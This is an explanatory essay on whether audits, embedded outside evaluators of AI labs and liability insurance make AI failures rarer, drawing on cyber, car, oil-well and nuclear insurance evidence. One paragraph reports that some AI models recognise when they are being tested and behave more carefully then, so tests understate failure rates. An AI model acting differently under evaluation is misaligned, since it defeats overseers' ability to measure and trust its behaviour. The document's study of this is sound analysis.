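None of these cases shows that fewer harmful failures followed. Showing that requires comparing outcomes across many companies, and a simple comparison can give the wrong answer. Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which used a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms from 2020–21. The survey asked about 20 security controls and whether the firm had had to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months. In a simple regression, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point *higher* probability of an attack.

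Firms with more security controls probably reported more attacks because many firms buy controls after an attack, and because firms that expect to be targets buy more of them. It is less likely that controls such as antivirus software attract hackers. The survey did not record when each firm adopted its controls, so the researchers could not simply look at what happened afterwards.

The researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but affects attacks only through those controls. Israel's cyber directorate had issued security guidance in June 2017, well before the period the survey asked about. Of the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The researchers compared these firms with the rest, adjusting for size, industry and internet use.

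The simplest example of the calculation uses six basic controls, including strong passwords, two-factor authentication and regular updates. Firms that implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack. If the six controls explain that whole difference, having them lowers the probability of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenues, sell online and use cloud services, the estimated probability falls from 80% to 42%.

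The direction of the estimated effect is more convincing than its size. The 95% confidence interval around the 38-point fall runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5 (p = 0.09). Gandal and colleagues also make a strong assumption: they treat implementing the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and think it reasonable that vigilance affects attacks only through the controls. But a firm that acts on 140 pages of government guidance may well do other useful things that the survey didn't count, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the six controls. Some firms may also have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which the researchers argue would make their estimate too small.

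The outcome, too, only approximates the failure rate, because "handling" an attack included dealing with unsuccessful attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled one reported any harm.

### From controls to audits

An audit affects incidents only through the changes it leads to, so we would learn little about audits from even a perfect estimate of what controls do. Two-factor authentication, for example, stops a thief with a stolen password whether or not anyone audits the firm. In the Israeli estimates, each extra control lowers the probability of an attack by 4.7 points, so an audit that prompted a firm to add two controls would lower it by about 9 points, while one that only confirmed the 15 controls the average firm already had would not change it.

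The research on certification that Gandal and colleagues cite is not very encouraging. A 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found that certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, had mixed effects on technical security. A 2019 study found that when companies became compliant with the same standard, their share prices tended to do worse than expected, which suggests that investors didn't think the certificate would pay for itself.

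Researchers are still working out how to audit AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a process that includes interviews with everyone involved in a system, a scale for rating how well the system follows best practice, and a report template drawn from accounting. The early validation consisted of interviewing experts and trying the process on two systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. This is a sensible way to learn whether people can use the process, but it doesn't measure whether the systems fail less often afterwards.

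A study to measure whether audits reduce failures would have to be fairly large. Suppose audits cut the yearly probability of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 430 audited systems and 430 unaudited ones for a year. They would also need to assign audits at random. Otherwise, careful companies might volunteer for audits, which would make audits look more effective than they are, or customers might demand audits from companies that had just had a failure, which would make audits look less effective.

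### Tests that do not resemble use

Tests are least informative about rare failures, which are often the ones that matter most. According to a rule of thumb in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has about a 50–50 chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

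Aircraft engineers avoid the problem because they understand their systems almost completely and can argue in detail that the design contains no dangerous faults. With that prior confidence, a failure-free test supports a prediction about ten times as far ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for systems that learn their behaviour from data, so they recommend surrounding such systems with simpler "guards" that engineers can check properly. The refund agent needs far less reliability than an aircraft, but it could still use a guard, in this case an ordinary program that checks the purchase date against the refund policy before any money is sent. The agent could still falsely promise a refund, but the guard would block the payment.

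Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If the refund agent is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, its failure rate in 6,000 trials may be well below its failure rate with customers, and another 6,000 trials of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

An audit also goes out of date when the system changes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold between annual audits. They also find that capability is improving faster than reliability and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, so losses could rise even if the failure rate fell. They nevertheless suggest that insurers set premiums using test scores in place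 of the missing claims data, which would work only if the scores predict failures. Trout works for an AI insurance company and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in the answer but also a good reason to want it to be accurate.

### What outside evaluators can see

Some of these weaknesses arise because evaluators arrive late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which evaluates models for deception and similar behaviour, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing only the final version also can't show whether a company's own monitoring covers all of its models, or how staff respond to a warning.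 OpenAI had given outside groups some earlier versions of its models since GPT-4, but evaluators increasingly want to work inside the companies.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

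OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it set up pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms as six staff for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which should make it harder to mistake a narrow review for proof that there are no problems.

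The shortest of these pilots may be the most useful for judging release gates. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The result in the example above depended on the assumption that the test catches 70% of faulty systems, and Transluce is in effect checking the equivalent assumption for OpenAI's tests.

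Embedded evaluators are probably a stronger deterrent than launch-week testers, since they can see how staff make decisions. But the effect should be weaker where staff know in advance what the evaluators will examine and when they will leave. Companies also have considerable control over whether an evaluation happens. Most of the assessments listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the developer, although METR accepts no payment for them.

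Deep access helps buyers less, because much of what evaluators learn is confidential. In late November 2026, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about redactions in a METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A retailer comparing two developers' safety reports would face the same difficulty, although the METR report wasn't about product failures.

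### Low demand for outside assurance

Most companies that use AI have no evaluators on site and have never asked for any. At a workshop in Glasgow that Partnership on AI co-hosted, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* attributes the low demand to unclear regulatory expectations, companies' fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks and of what assurance can offer. In defence and security, where errors can have very serious consequences, Imperial College London found some of the same obstacles, along with a lack of funding and slow procurement.

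Companies that pay for outside assurance mostly pay for a check before launch. According to Pratt, companies request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. This is unfortunate, because monitoring could show when a pre-launch test had failed to measure what mattered or gone out of date.

Partnership on AI thinks that regulation, liability or market expectations have to create demand for assurance. When the workshop's organisers asked which measures were most promising, 46% of the 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through public registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents. Fewer chose promoting insurance. Researchers could also use incident reports to compare the number of failures in audited and unaudited systems.

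## When insurance weakens prevention and when it strengthens it

An insurance payout only moves the cost of a failure from one party to another, but having to pay it gives the insurer its own reason to make failures rarer. Whether failures become more or less common depends on how hard the insurer works to prevent them, how much less careful its customers become because they are insured, and how careful they were before they bought the policy.

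Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a general account of how these forces combine. Cristian Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that the research came before the job and that AIUC did not fund it. Not all the findings suit the company, since Trout sees the least room for improvement in small failures that hurt customers, which is what the AI policies on sale in 2025 covered.

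### Trout's account

Trout starts from the efficient level of care, at which one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. For the retailer in the earlier example, this was $34,700 a year. Real companies may spend less, for reasons Trout calls distortions. When such a company buys insurance, moral hazard reduces its care further, while the insurer's efforts increase it. If the insurer's efforts have the larger effect, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect", and the company ends up closer to the efficient level than it was without cover.

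Insurance therefore can't improve the level of care at a company that was already taking the right amount. The retailer was already doing so, and with full cover and a 25% loading it failed slightly less often, but the extra prevention cost more than it saved. Trout would not count this as a success, though someone who only wants fewer AI failures might.

Trout also separates a company's care, which determines the failure rate, from its activity, which for the refund agent is the number of conversations. An insurer that knew nothing about testing could still charge for each conversation. The retailer would then use the agent less and have fewer failures in total, but each conversation would be as risky as before.

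The effect of insurance on prevention also depends on whether the victims are customers. Retailers that lose money on a bad refund agent can switch to another vendor, so the vendor has a reason to take care even if no court ever makes it pay. In such cases, insurance can do less to strengthen or weaken prevention. But a courier whom the agent falsely accuses of theft has no contract to cancel, and so can't put the same pressure on the vendor. Trout expects insurance to do the most good where outsiders bear the harm and the accidents are rare and very large, with losses above $100 million.

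### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The standard example of a distortion is a company with too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because a court can't make it pay more than it has.

Suppose a start-up with $400,000 in assets sells the refund agent to retailers. A faulty update would leave it owing them $1,000,000. As before, the chance of failure each year is 10% with no prevention and halves with every $34,700 spent on prevention. If the failure happens, the start-up loses its $400,000 and closes, and the retailers bear the other $600,000.

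The first dollar spent on prevention takes $2 off the total expected loss, but only 80 cents off the start-up's share. The start-up therefore spends nothing on prevention and fails 10% of the time.

Now suppose the start-up must carry full cover, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected loss, lowering it as the start-up spends more on prevention. The start-up then pays for the whole expected loss through its premium, so it spends about $34,700 on prevention. Its chance of failure falls to 5%, and its premium is $50,000.

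The start-up would not buy this policy by choice. Its average cost rises from $40,000 to $84,700 a year, because it used to leave most of the loss to its customers. The customers gain $60,000 a year, the average loss that nobody compensated them for before. Together, the start-up and its customers are $15,300 a year better off.

All of this requires a premium that responds to prevention. Under full cover, the start-up's assets no longer matter, and its prevention depends only on the premium, as the retailer's did. What insurance changes therefore depends on how the company behaved before:

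| Fall in premium per dollar of expected loss prevented | Chance of failure under full cover | Effect on the retailer (5% uninsured) | Effect on the start-up (10% uninsured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents or less | 10% | Doubles | No change |
| 75 cents | 6.7% | Rises by a third | Falls by a third |
| $1 | 5% | No change | Halves |

An insurer that sees prevention imperfectly and gives a discount of 75 cents on the dollar therefore makes the solvent retailer less safe and the start-up safer. The start-up can't become less safe because it took no precautions before it was insured. A start-up with somewhat more to lose, say $600,000, would spend something on prevention if uninsured but nothing under a flat premium.

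Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that money the start-up spends on prevention is money its creditors can't take if a failure happens anyway, so its owners bear the cost only in years without a failure. With a 10% chance of failure, the first dollar of prevention costs them 90 cents on average. It saves them only 80 cents, so the start-up in the example still spends nothing. But if it had $480,000, the first dollar would save them 96 cents and be worth spending. In theory, a company with few assets could even take too much care. Steven Shavell noted that Beard's effect matters less when failures are rare. At a 1% chance of failure, it lowers the owners' cost of that first dollar by only a cent. The effect also doesn't apply to mitigation.

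The largest AI developers are not judgment-proof in this sense. Trout estimated in 2025 that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. These four companies could therefore pay for any loss that an insurer would agree to cover. Trout had thought judgment-proofness was the industry's main distortion, but concluded that others probably matter more.

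### Copied research, shared reputations and overconfidence

A company may spend too little on safety research because its rivals can copy the results. Suppose a $60,000 project would stop refund agents from inventing policies and save each of five vendors $20,000. No vendor would pay for it alone, although the five together would save $100,000. An insurer that covered all five could profit from funding the project, as long as premiums fell more slowly than claims. An insurer that covered only two would save at most $40,000, so it would not pay for the project either.

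Companies in the same industry can also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised they were "hostages of each other", since a meltdown at any plant could turn the public against all of them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactors, embarrassing facts about both emerged, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Still, each operator would rather have the others pay for precautions. An ordinary insurer only partly solves this problem, because it pays for accidents but not for the industry's lost sales. A mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders, so its owners bear both losses.

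Overconfidence is harder to put into a formula. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and research finds technology founders more optimistic than most people. Competition can make this worse, because the first company to release a risky product may be the one that most underestimated the risk. Insurers, by contrast, assess rare losses as part of their business, and European regulators require them to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200.

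But insurers also overlook some risks. American insurers typically included terrorism coverage in standard commercial policies at no extra charge before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout's explanation is that insurers price risks fairly well once they have noticed them, even with little data, but do badly with risks nobody has thought of. If so, an insurer is a useful check on a founder who ignores a known danger, but little help with an unknown one.

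The risk of bankruptcy can make a company too careful as well as too careless. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled companies that could go bankrupt either because they earn too little or because they cause an accident. A company spends less on safety if low earnings are the bigger threat, but if accidents are, its owners may take more care than is efficient, because they would lose all their future profits as well as their present assets. Insurance would remove some of their fear of that loss, so it could make such a company less careful even if the premium were fair.

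### What insurers can do about prevention

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, catalogues the ways insurers influence their customers, and Trout's list largely follows it. The simplest method is retention, the part of a loss that the company still bears, for example through a deductible. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that retention is just the absence of insurance. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal. But retention seems a poor tool for the start-up, which might not be able to pay a large deductible after a failure.

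Insurers can also use risk-based pricing, setting each customer's premium according to that customer's risk. Car insurers raise premiums after accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, sends engineers to inspect them and adds a surcharge to the premium if they find weaknesses. The surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's safety index, so the engineers seem to be measuring real differences in safety.

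Setting conditions is cruder than pricing, but the insurer only needs to know whether the company has a safeguard, not how much the safeguard is worth. For the refund agent, the condition might be an ordinary program that blocks refunds outside the company's refund policy. The insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks the safeguard, but a company that doesn't need the cover can go without both.

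Inspection and monitoring let insurers see prevention and set premiums accordingly. Some American car insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman in which safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and became 30% safer still after signing up. This is encouraging because the improvement came on top of the tendency of safer drivers to enroll. But the result concerns drivers who agreed to be monitored, and the effect on everyone else might be smaller or larger.

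Insurers also give advice, such as safety training, though a company might be able to buy this separately. They may also encourage care by threatening not to pay if a customer breaks the policy's terms. But if an insurer does refuse to pay, and the company can't pay the damages itself, the victims go uncompensated.

Insurers' safety research and lobbying affect companies and people who never bought a policy. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. The institute has also studied headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers. Insurers later lobbied for a law requiring airbags.

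Insurers have a reason to reduce the risks they cover, because once they have sold a policy for a fixed premium, they keep whatever they would have paid on claims that don't happen. Lower risks also let them charge less than their competitors and sell to more people. But picking safer customers is a cheaper way to reduce claims. An insurer that turns away every careless vendor will have an excellent claims record even if it hasn't prevented any failures.

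### Car insurance and traffic deaths

Some of the best evidence of moral hazard comes from American drivers. Most states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates how insurance affects driving, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Simply comparing states would have been misleading, because a state's accident rate may itself affect how many people insure. The paper therefore uses the new laws as an instrumental variable, the method that Gandal and colleagues used for security controls.

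The laws reduced the share of uninsured motorists by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Each percentage-point drop in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. The result held when Cohen and Dehejia adjusted for miles driven, so increased driving doesn't seem to fully explain it.

This effect is surprisingly large. If the newly insured had been average drivers, that 1% of drivers would have accounted for roughly 1% of deaths, and they would have had to become three times as dangerous to raise total deaths by 2%. Cohen and Dehejia suspect that uninsured drivers are riskier than average, which makes the estimate easier to believe. But drivers who were already twice as dangerous as average would still have had to cause twice as many deaths as before.

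The direct effect of the laws on deaths is much less clear. Deaths fell slightly after a state made insurance compulsory in the basic comparison and rose slightly in a comparison limited to a few years around each law, but neither change was statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia attribute this to drivers who stayed uninsured and, because they were now breaking the law, drove more carefully to avoid attention. The study is therefore reasonable causal evidence that insurance made some people drive less carefully, but weak evidence that compulsory insurance caused more deaths overall.

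Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other, raised deaths by about 6%. Earlier studies of these laws had variously found increases, decreases or no effect. According to Trout, the wider research comparing no-fault states with others finds no conclusive evidence of higher accident rates. *On the road again* examined the minimum cover that states require and found that increases between 1982 and 2006 were associated with higher death rates. This is consistent with moral hazard, although states that raised their minimums may have differed in other ways.

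Compulsory insurance didn't make drivers more careful, although the start-up example might suggest it would, since many uninsured drivers have few assets. This is probably because insurers at the time could see a driver's past claims but not how fast they drove. Drivers also have a reason to be careful that no insurer can remove, since a crash might kill them. Software vendors don't face that risk when their products fail, so moral hazard could be worse for AI than for cars.

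### Oil wells and fuel tanks

Oil and gas drilling in Texas provides good evidence that insurance can strengthen prevention. A law that took effect in 2001 required drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage that their own assets could not cover. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to study what happens when companies can no longer escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Before the law, small drillers had often been able to do so, unlike most large ones.

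*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water-protection rules after the law, while large drillers' violations barely changed. This difference is evidence that the law caused the drop, because better drilling technology or laxer inspectors would probably have affected both groups. Insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for damage, so a small company with a history of leaks had the most to gain from improving its safety.

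Some drillers became more careful, but many small ones cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Water pollution falls partly because insurance makes some companies more careful and partly because it makes careless companies too expensive to run. An insurer's overheads can also make cover unaffordable for a small company that was safe.

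Companies can also respond by moving a risk to someone who has less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that owners of low-revenue oil and gas wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania were especially likely to transfer them to low-revenue companies. The new owners were less likely to plug the wells at the end of their lives, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 each, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The transfers may partly reflect small companies' lower operating costs, so they don't prove that the sellers were trying to avoid liability. Still, a software company could do something similar by putting its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

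Insurance seems to have a similar effect on underground fuel tanks as on the Texas wells. Trout cites 2011 research by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues as evidence that insurance reduces serious leaks. Trout doesn't give the size of the effect, so this supports little more than the direction of Boomhower's result. For frequent, minor pollution, Trout cites one study in which insurance made companies' environmental performance worse and another in which it helped only a little. These findings match the prediction that insurance does more good for large, rare losses, but a handful of studies of different industries can't rule out other explanations.

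### Directors, factories and reactors

Insurers don't always try to prevent the losses they cover. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, a 2006 article by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, examines the companies that insure directors and officers against lawsuits. According to Trout's summary, these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. This finding doesn't show whether directors did more harm because they were insured, which would require a comparison with uninsured directors.

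Supporters of insurance often point to workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for injuries at work, and insurers began sending inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout says the resulting improvements cut injury rates by 50% between 1926 and 1945. But this trend doesn't show how far injuries would have fallen without insurers. Factories were also replacing their machinery, the mix of industries was changing, and the new liability would have given employers a reason to prevent injuries even without insurance.

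The same problem affects a number in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by Trout and two of AIUC's co-founders, Dattani and Kvist. They say that insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. Insurers no doubt contributed, but so did better roads, better hospitals and seat belts, and the fall continued through the decades in which Cohen and Dehejia found that insurance was making drivers less careful. Insurers as a group can make driving safer through research while each policy makes its holder a bit more reckless.

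Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. After Three Mile Island, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. A plant owner must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the institute's inspections now affect the owner's premium.

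However, a federal regulator also oversaw these plants and could revoke their licences. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to that regulator, so the private system seems to have worked partly by relying on the government's power. American Nuclear Insurers also already insured the industry when the Three Mile Island accident happened. There might have been more accidents without insurance, but there is no uninsured nuclear industry to compare with.

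There is better evidence that nuclear insurers understood the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government's most recent estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure much closer. Accurate pricing doesn't by itself make a reactor safer, but an insurer whose risk estimate is off by a factor of 50 can't reward prevention properly.

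Simple comparisons can also make insurance seem to encourage care more than it does. People who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, probably because anxious people do both. A comparison showing that insured companies test their AI systems more would have the same weakness.

### Why some insurers try and others don't

Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers to regulators. Both have to work out how likely a harm is and which safety measures are worth their cost, but an insurer loses money if it gets this wrong. Abraham and Schwarcz reply, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), that insurers often do much less to reduce risk than this comparison suggests. For example, they may underprice a risk to win customers or encourage superficial safety measures.

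Neither side denies the other's examples. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and that specialist insurers can be good at it. The two sides disagree about how often an insurer will find prevention worth paying for, and much of that disagreement is about who gets the benefit. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 helping the start-up fix its refund agent. A competing insurer that spent nothing on the fix can see that the start-up is now a better risk and offer it a cheaper policy next year. The start-up might also decide that it no longer needs insurance. An insurer that expects either outcome will spend less on prevention.

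An insurer with no competitors doesn't have this worry. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance to support the idea that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. A mutual can also keep the benefit, since its customers own it and get back any surplus. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. This may partly reflect selection, because companies that already trust each other and care about safety would find it easier to form a mutual.

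The size of the policy matters because inspections cost money. Sending an engineer to a reactor makes sense when the insurer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. For a policy with a $5,000 premium, the insurer will probably send a questionnaire. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. A retailer's policy for an ordinary refund agent would have a lower limit than that.

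Even a diligent liability insurer might not prevent harm, because it pays only when its customer is legally liable. It can reduce its claims by making accidents rarer or by making them harder to sue over, and will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached the employers on avoiding lawsuits, and did less to make their workplaces fairer. An AI company's insurer might similarly advise it not to write down the faults it finds, which would lower the insurer's costs but make assurance less useful.

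Trout thinks strict liability would help with this problem, because lawyers could no longer argue about whether the company had been careful. It would also remove a perverse incentive that arises under negligence, where courts often judge a company against its industry's normal practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has a reason to bring the worst companies up to the norm, but also a reason not to raise the norm, since that would make more of its customers negligent. So a monopoly insurer is probably most useful under strict liability, and could hold safety back under negligence.

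A long delay between harm and claim also weakens the insurer's influence. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and many of the lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. A higher premium after a claim can't change the behaviour of a company that has closed. Delay is less of a problem with the refund agent, because most wrong refunds show up within weeks, but an AI system that gives slightly bad medical or financial advice could take years to produce its first claim.

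Insurers are also worse at preventing losses when the risk keeps changing, because a safeguard that worked last year may not be worth requiring this year. Criminals are especially difficult because they adapt to whatever their victims do. They may also prefer insured victims, who can afford a larger ransom. Kidnapping insurers have kept this problem under some control, and Trout notes that there are few enough of them to coordinate. Cyber insurers also face criminals who adapt, but many more insurers compete in that market.

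## How cyber insurers assess and price security

Cyber insurers have been selling cover for almost thirty years, long enough for researchers to check whether they reward prevention. Their policies pay for losses from events such as data theft and ransomware. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security began holding workshops on cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would spread good security practice. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) describes similar interest from the European Union's cybersecurity agency in the same year and from the UK Cabinet Office in 2015.

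Little evidence supported this hope. Woods and Moore write in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that official reports from 2012 onwards suggested policies would contain "prescribed security controls and procedures", but that these reports relied largely on individuals' views of the market. Two years earlier, a review of the research had found no quantitative studies of cyber insurance markets.

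Insurers can reward prevention only if they can assess how secure a company is, charge less for better security, and notice if that security gets worse after the policy starts.

### Seeing how secure an applicant is

Insurers examined their customers' security most closely when the cyber insurance market began. In April 1997 AIG underwrote what most observers consider the first cyber policy, which covered up to $250,000 in legal costs and settlements. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025) reports that a website paid $2,500 a year for the policy, or 25% less ($1,875) if the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified its security.

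Other early insurers sent people to inspect applicants. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes applicants handing over their security policies, intrusion test results and the IT director's résumé. The insurer then examined their buildings, hiring procedures and networks. Careful companies benefited because they could prove they were careful. One underwriter, J.S. Wurzler, carried out 400 such assessments and in 2001 began charging customers 5 to 15% more if they used Microsoft's Windows NT.

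As the market grew, insurers gave up most of these inspections. New laws made companies tell customers about data breaches, which increased demand for cover, and by 2015 about 44 insurers were competing in the United States. Claims were also low. Mauro and Grossman put the 2015 loss ratio (the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims) at about 41% for American cyber insurance, against 69% for commercial property and casualty insurance. An insurer that insisted on a week of inspections would have lost customers to one that didn't, and it had no run of bad claims to justify the inspections.

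Underwriters at Lloyd's of London told Woods and Moore that brokers often replaced the written form with a phone call for larger clients, and that some questions on those calls went unanswered. Brokers also steered applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding process. Interviews for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) suggested that winning business could matter more to insurers than making the perfect underwriting decision. Small companies got the least scrutiny. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) reports that a small firm might answer as few as four questions, while insurers visited the sites of the largest British companies and even examined their hardware.

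Ransomware drove up cyber insurers' losses. By 2020 the average American loss ratio had risen quickly to 67%, though this was still slightly below the figure for property and casualty insurance as a whole. Results ranged from 25 cents in claims per dollar of premium to $1.14. Insurers raised prices, excluded more kinds of loss and began asking applicants harder questions. Jason Rebholz, then head of security at the insurer Corvus, told IT Brew that a company could once get most of the way to coverage by saying it had antivirus software and a firewall, but that medium-sized and large companies now faced at least 25 to 50 detailed questions.

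Insurers also began to treat some safeguards as nearly compulsory. These include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection, which monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, reports that Allianz turned down a financial company with inadequate endpoint and network protection, and an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and managed its backups poorly.

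Insurers' demands seem to have made companies buy more security. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested in their defences to apply for cyber insurance. Delinea found that about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise such numbers, and a company can buy a tool without switching it on everywhere. Still, this is some evidence that insurance and prevention are complements on the demand side, at least when insurers are strict.

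Insurers also started to check some of the answers themselves. Software can scan the internet-facing parts of an applicant's network for open entry points and programs that lack the latest security fixes. This shows fairly well what a criminal would see, since attackers run the same kind of scan. It is also cheap enough to use on small companies that no insurer would visit. An insurer that runs these scans is doing a basic form of assurance at its own expense.

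A scan from outside can't show whether staff share passwords or whether the backups work. Some companies set up decoy systems to attract hackers, and a scanner may count the decoy as a weakness. If a company has moved its data to a careless supplier, a scan of the company's own network may find no problems. Some cloud providers offer a view from inside. Google Cloud customers, for example, can send partner insurers a report that compares their settings with an industry benchmark.

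Questionnaires remain insurers' main source of information, but they cover many security controls without assessing most of them in depth. Steve Bielen, a security officer at a Belgian insurance broker, compared twelve questionnaires from major European insurers with the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list of basic defences. Bobbert, who supervised the research, reports in *The Future of Cyber Insurance* that each questionnaire touched on between 55% and 94% of the controls but assessed only 6% to 35% of them in meaningful depth. For example, a company that uses multi-factor authentication for email but not for its engineers' remote access could truthfully tick the box for multi-factor authentication, and the insurer would not learn about the gap. Few of the questionnaires covered how a company would respond to an attack and recover from it.

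Bobbert concludes that insurers should replace questionnaires with live data from customers' systems. The security firm that published the article sells services that provide such data, so there is more reason to doubt the recommendation than the percentages.

### What premiums respond to

Even a thorough assessment gives a company no reason to improve if the result doesn't affect its premium. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 96 pricing schedules that insurers had filed with American state regulators, and found that many didn't use assessment results to set premiums.

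The simplest schedules charged every customer the same premium. One insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, leaving 35% of the premium for its costs and profit. A small business that halved its chance of an attack would still have paid $153.

Other schedules set a base premium according to the company's size. In one, it was $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets and rose to $45,000 for one approaching $100 billion. Some insurers then adjusted for industry, for example multiplying the premium by 0.85 for accountants and by 1.20 for healthcare. Size and industry are reasonable guides to how much a company could lose, but the company can do little to change either.

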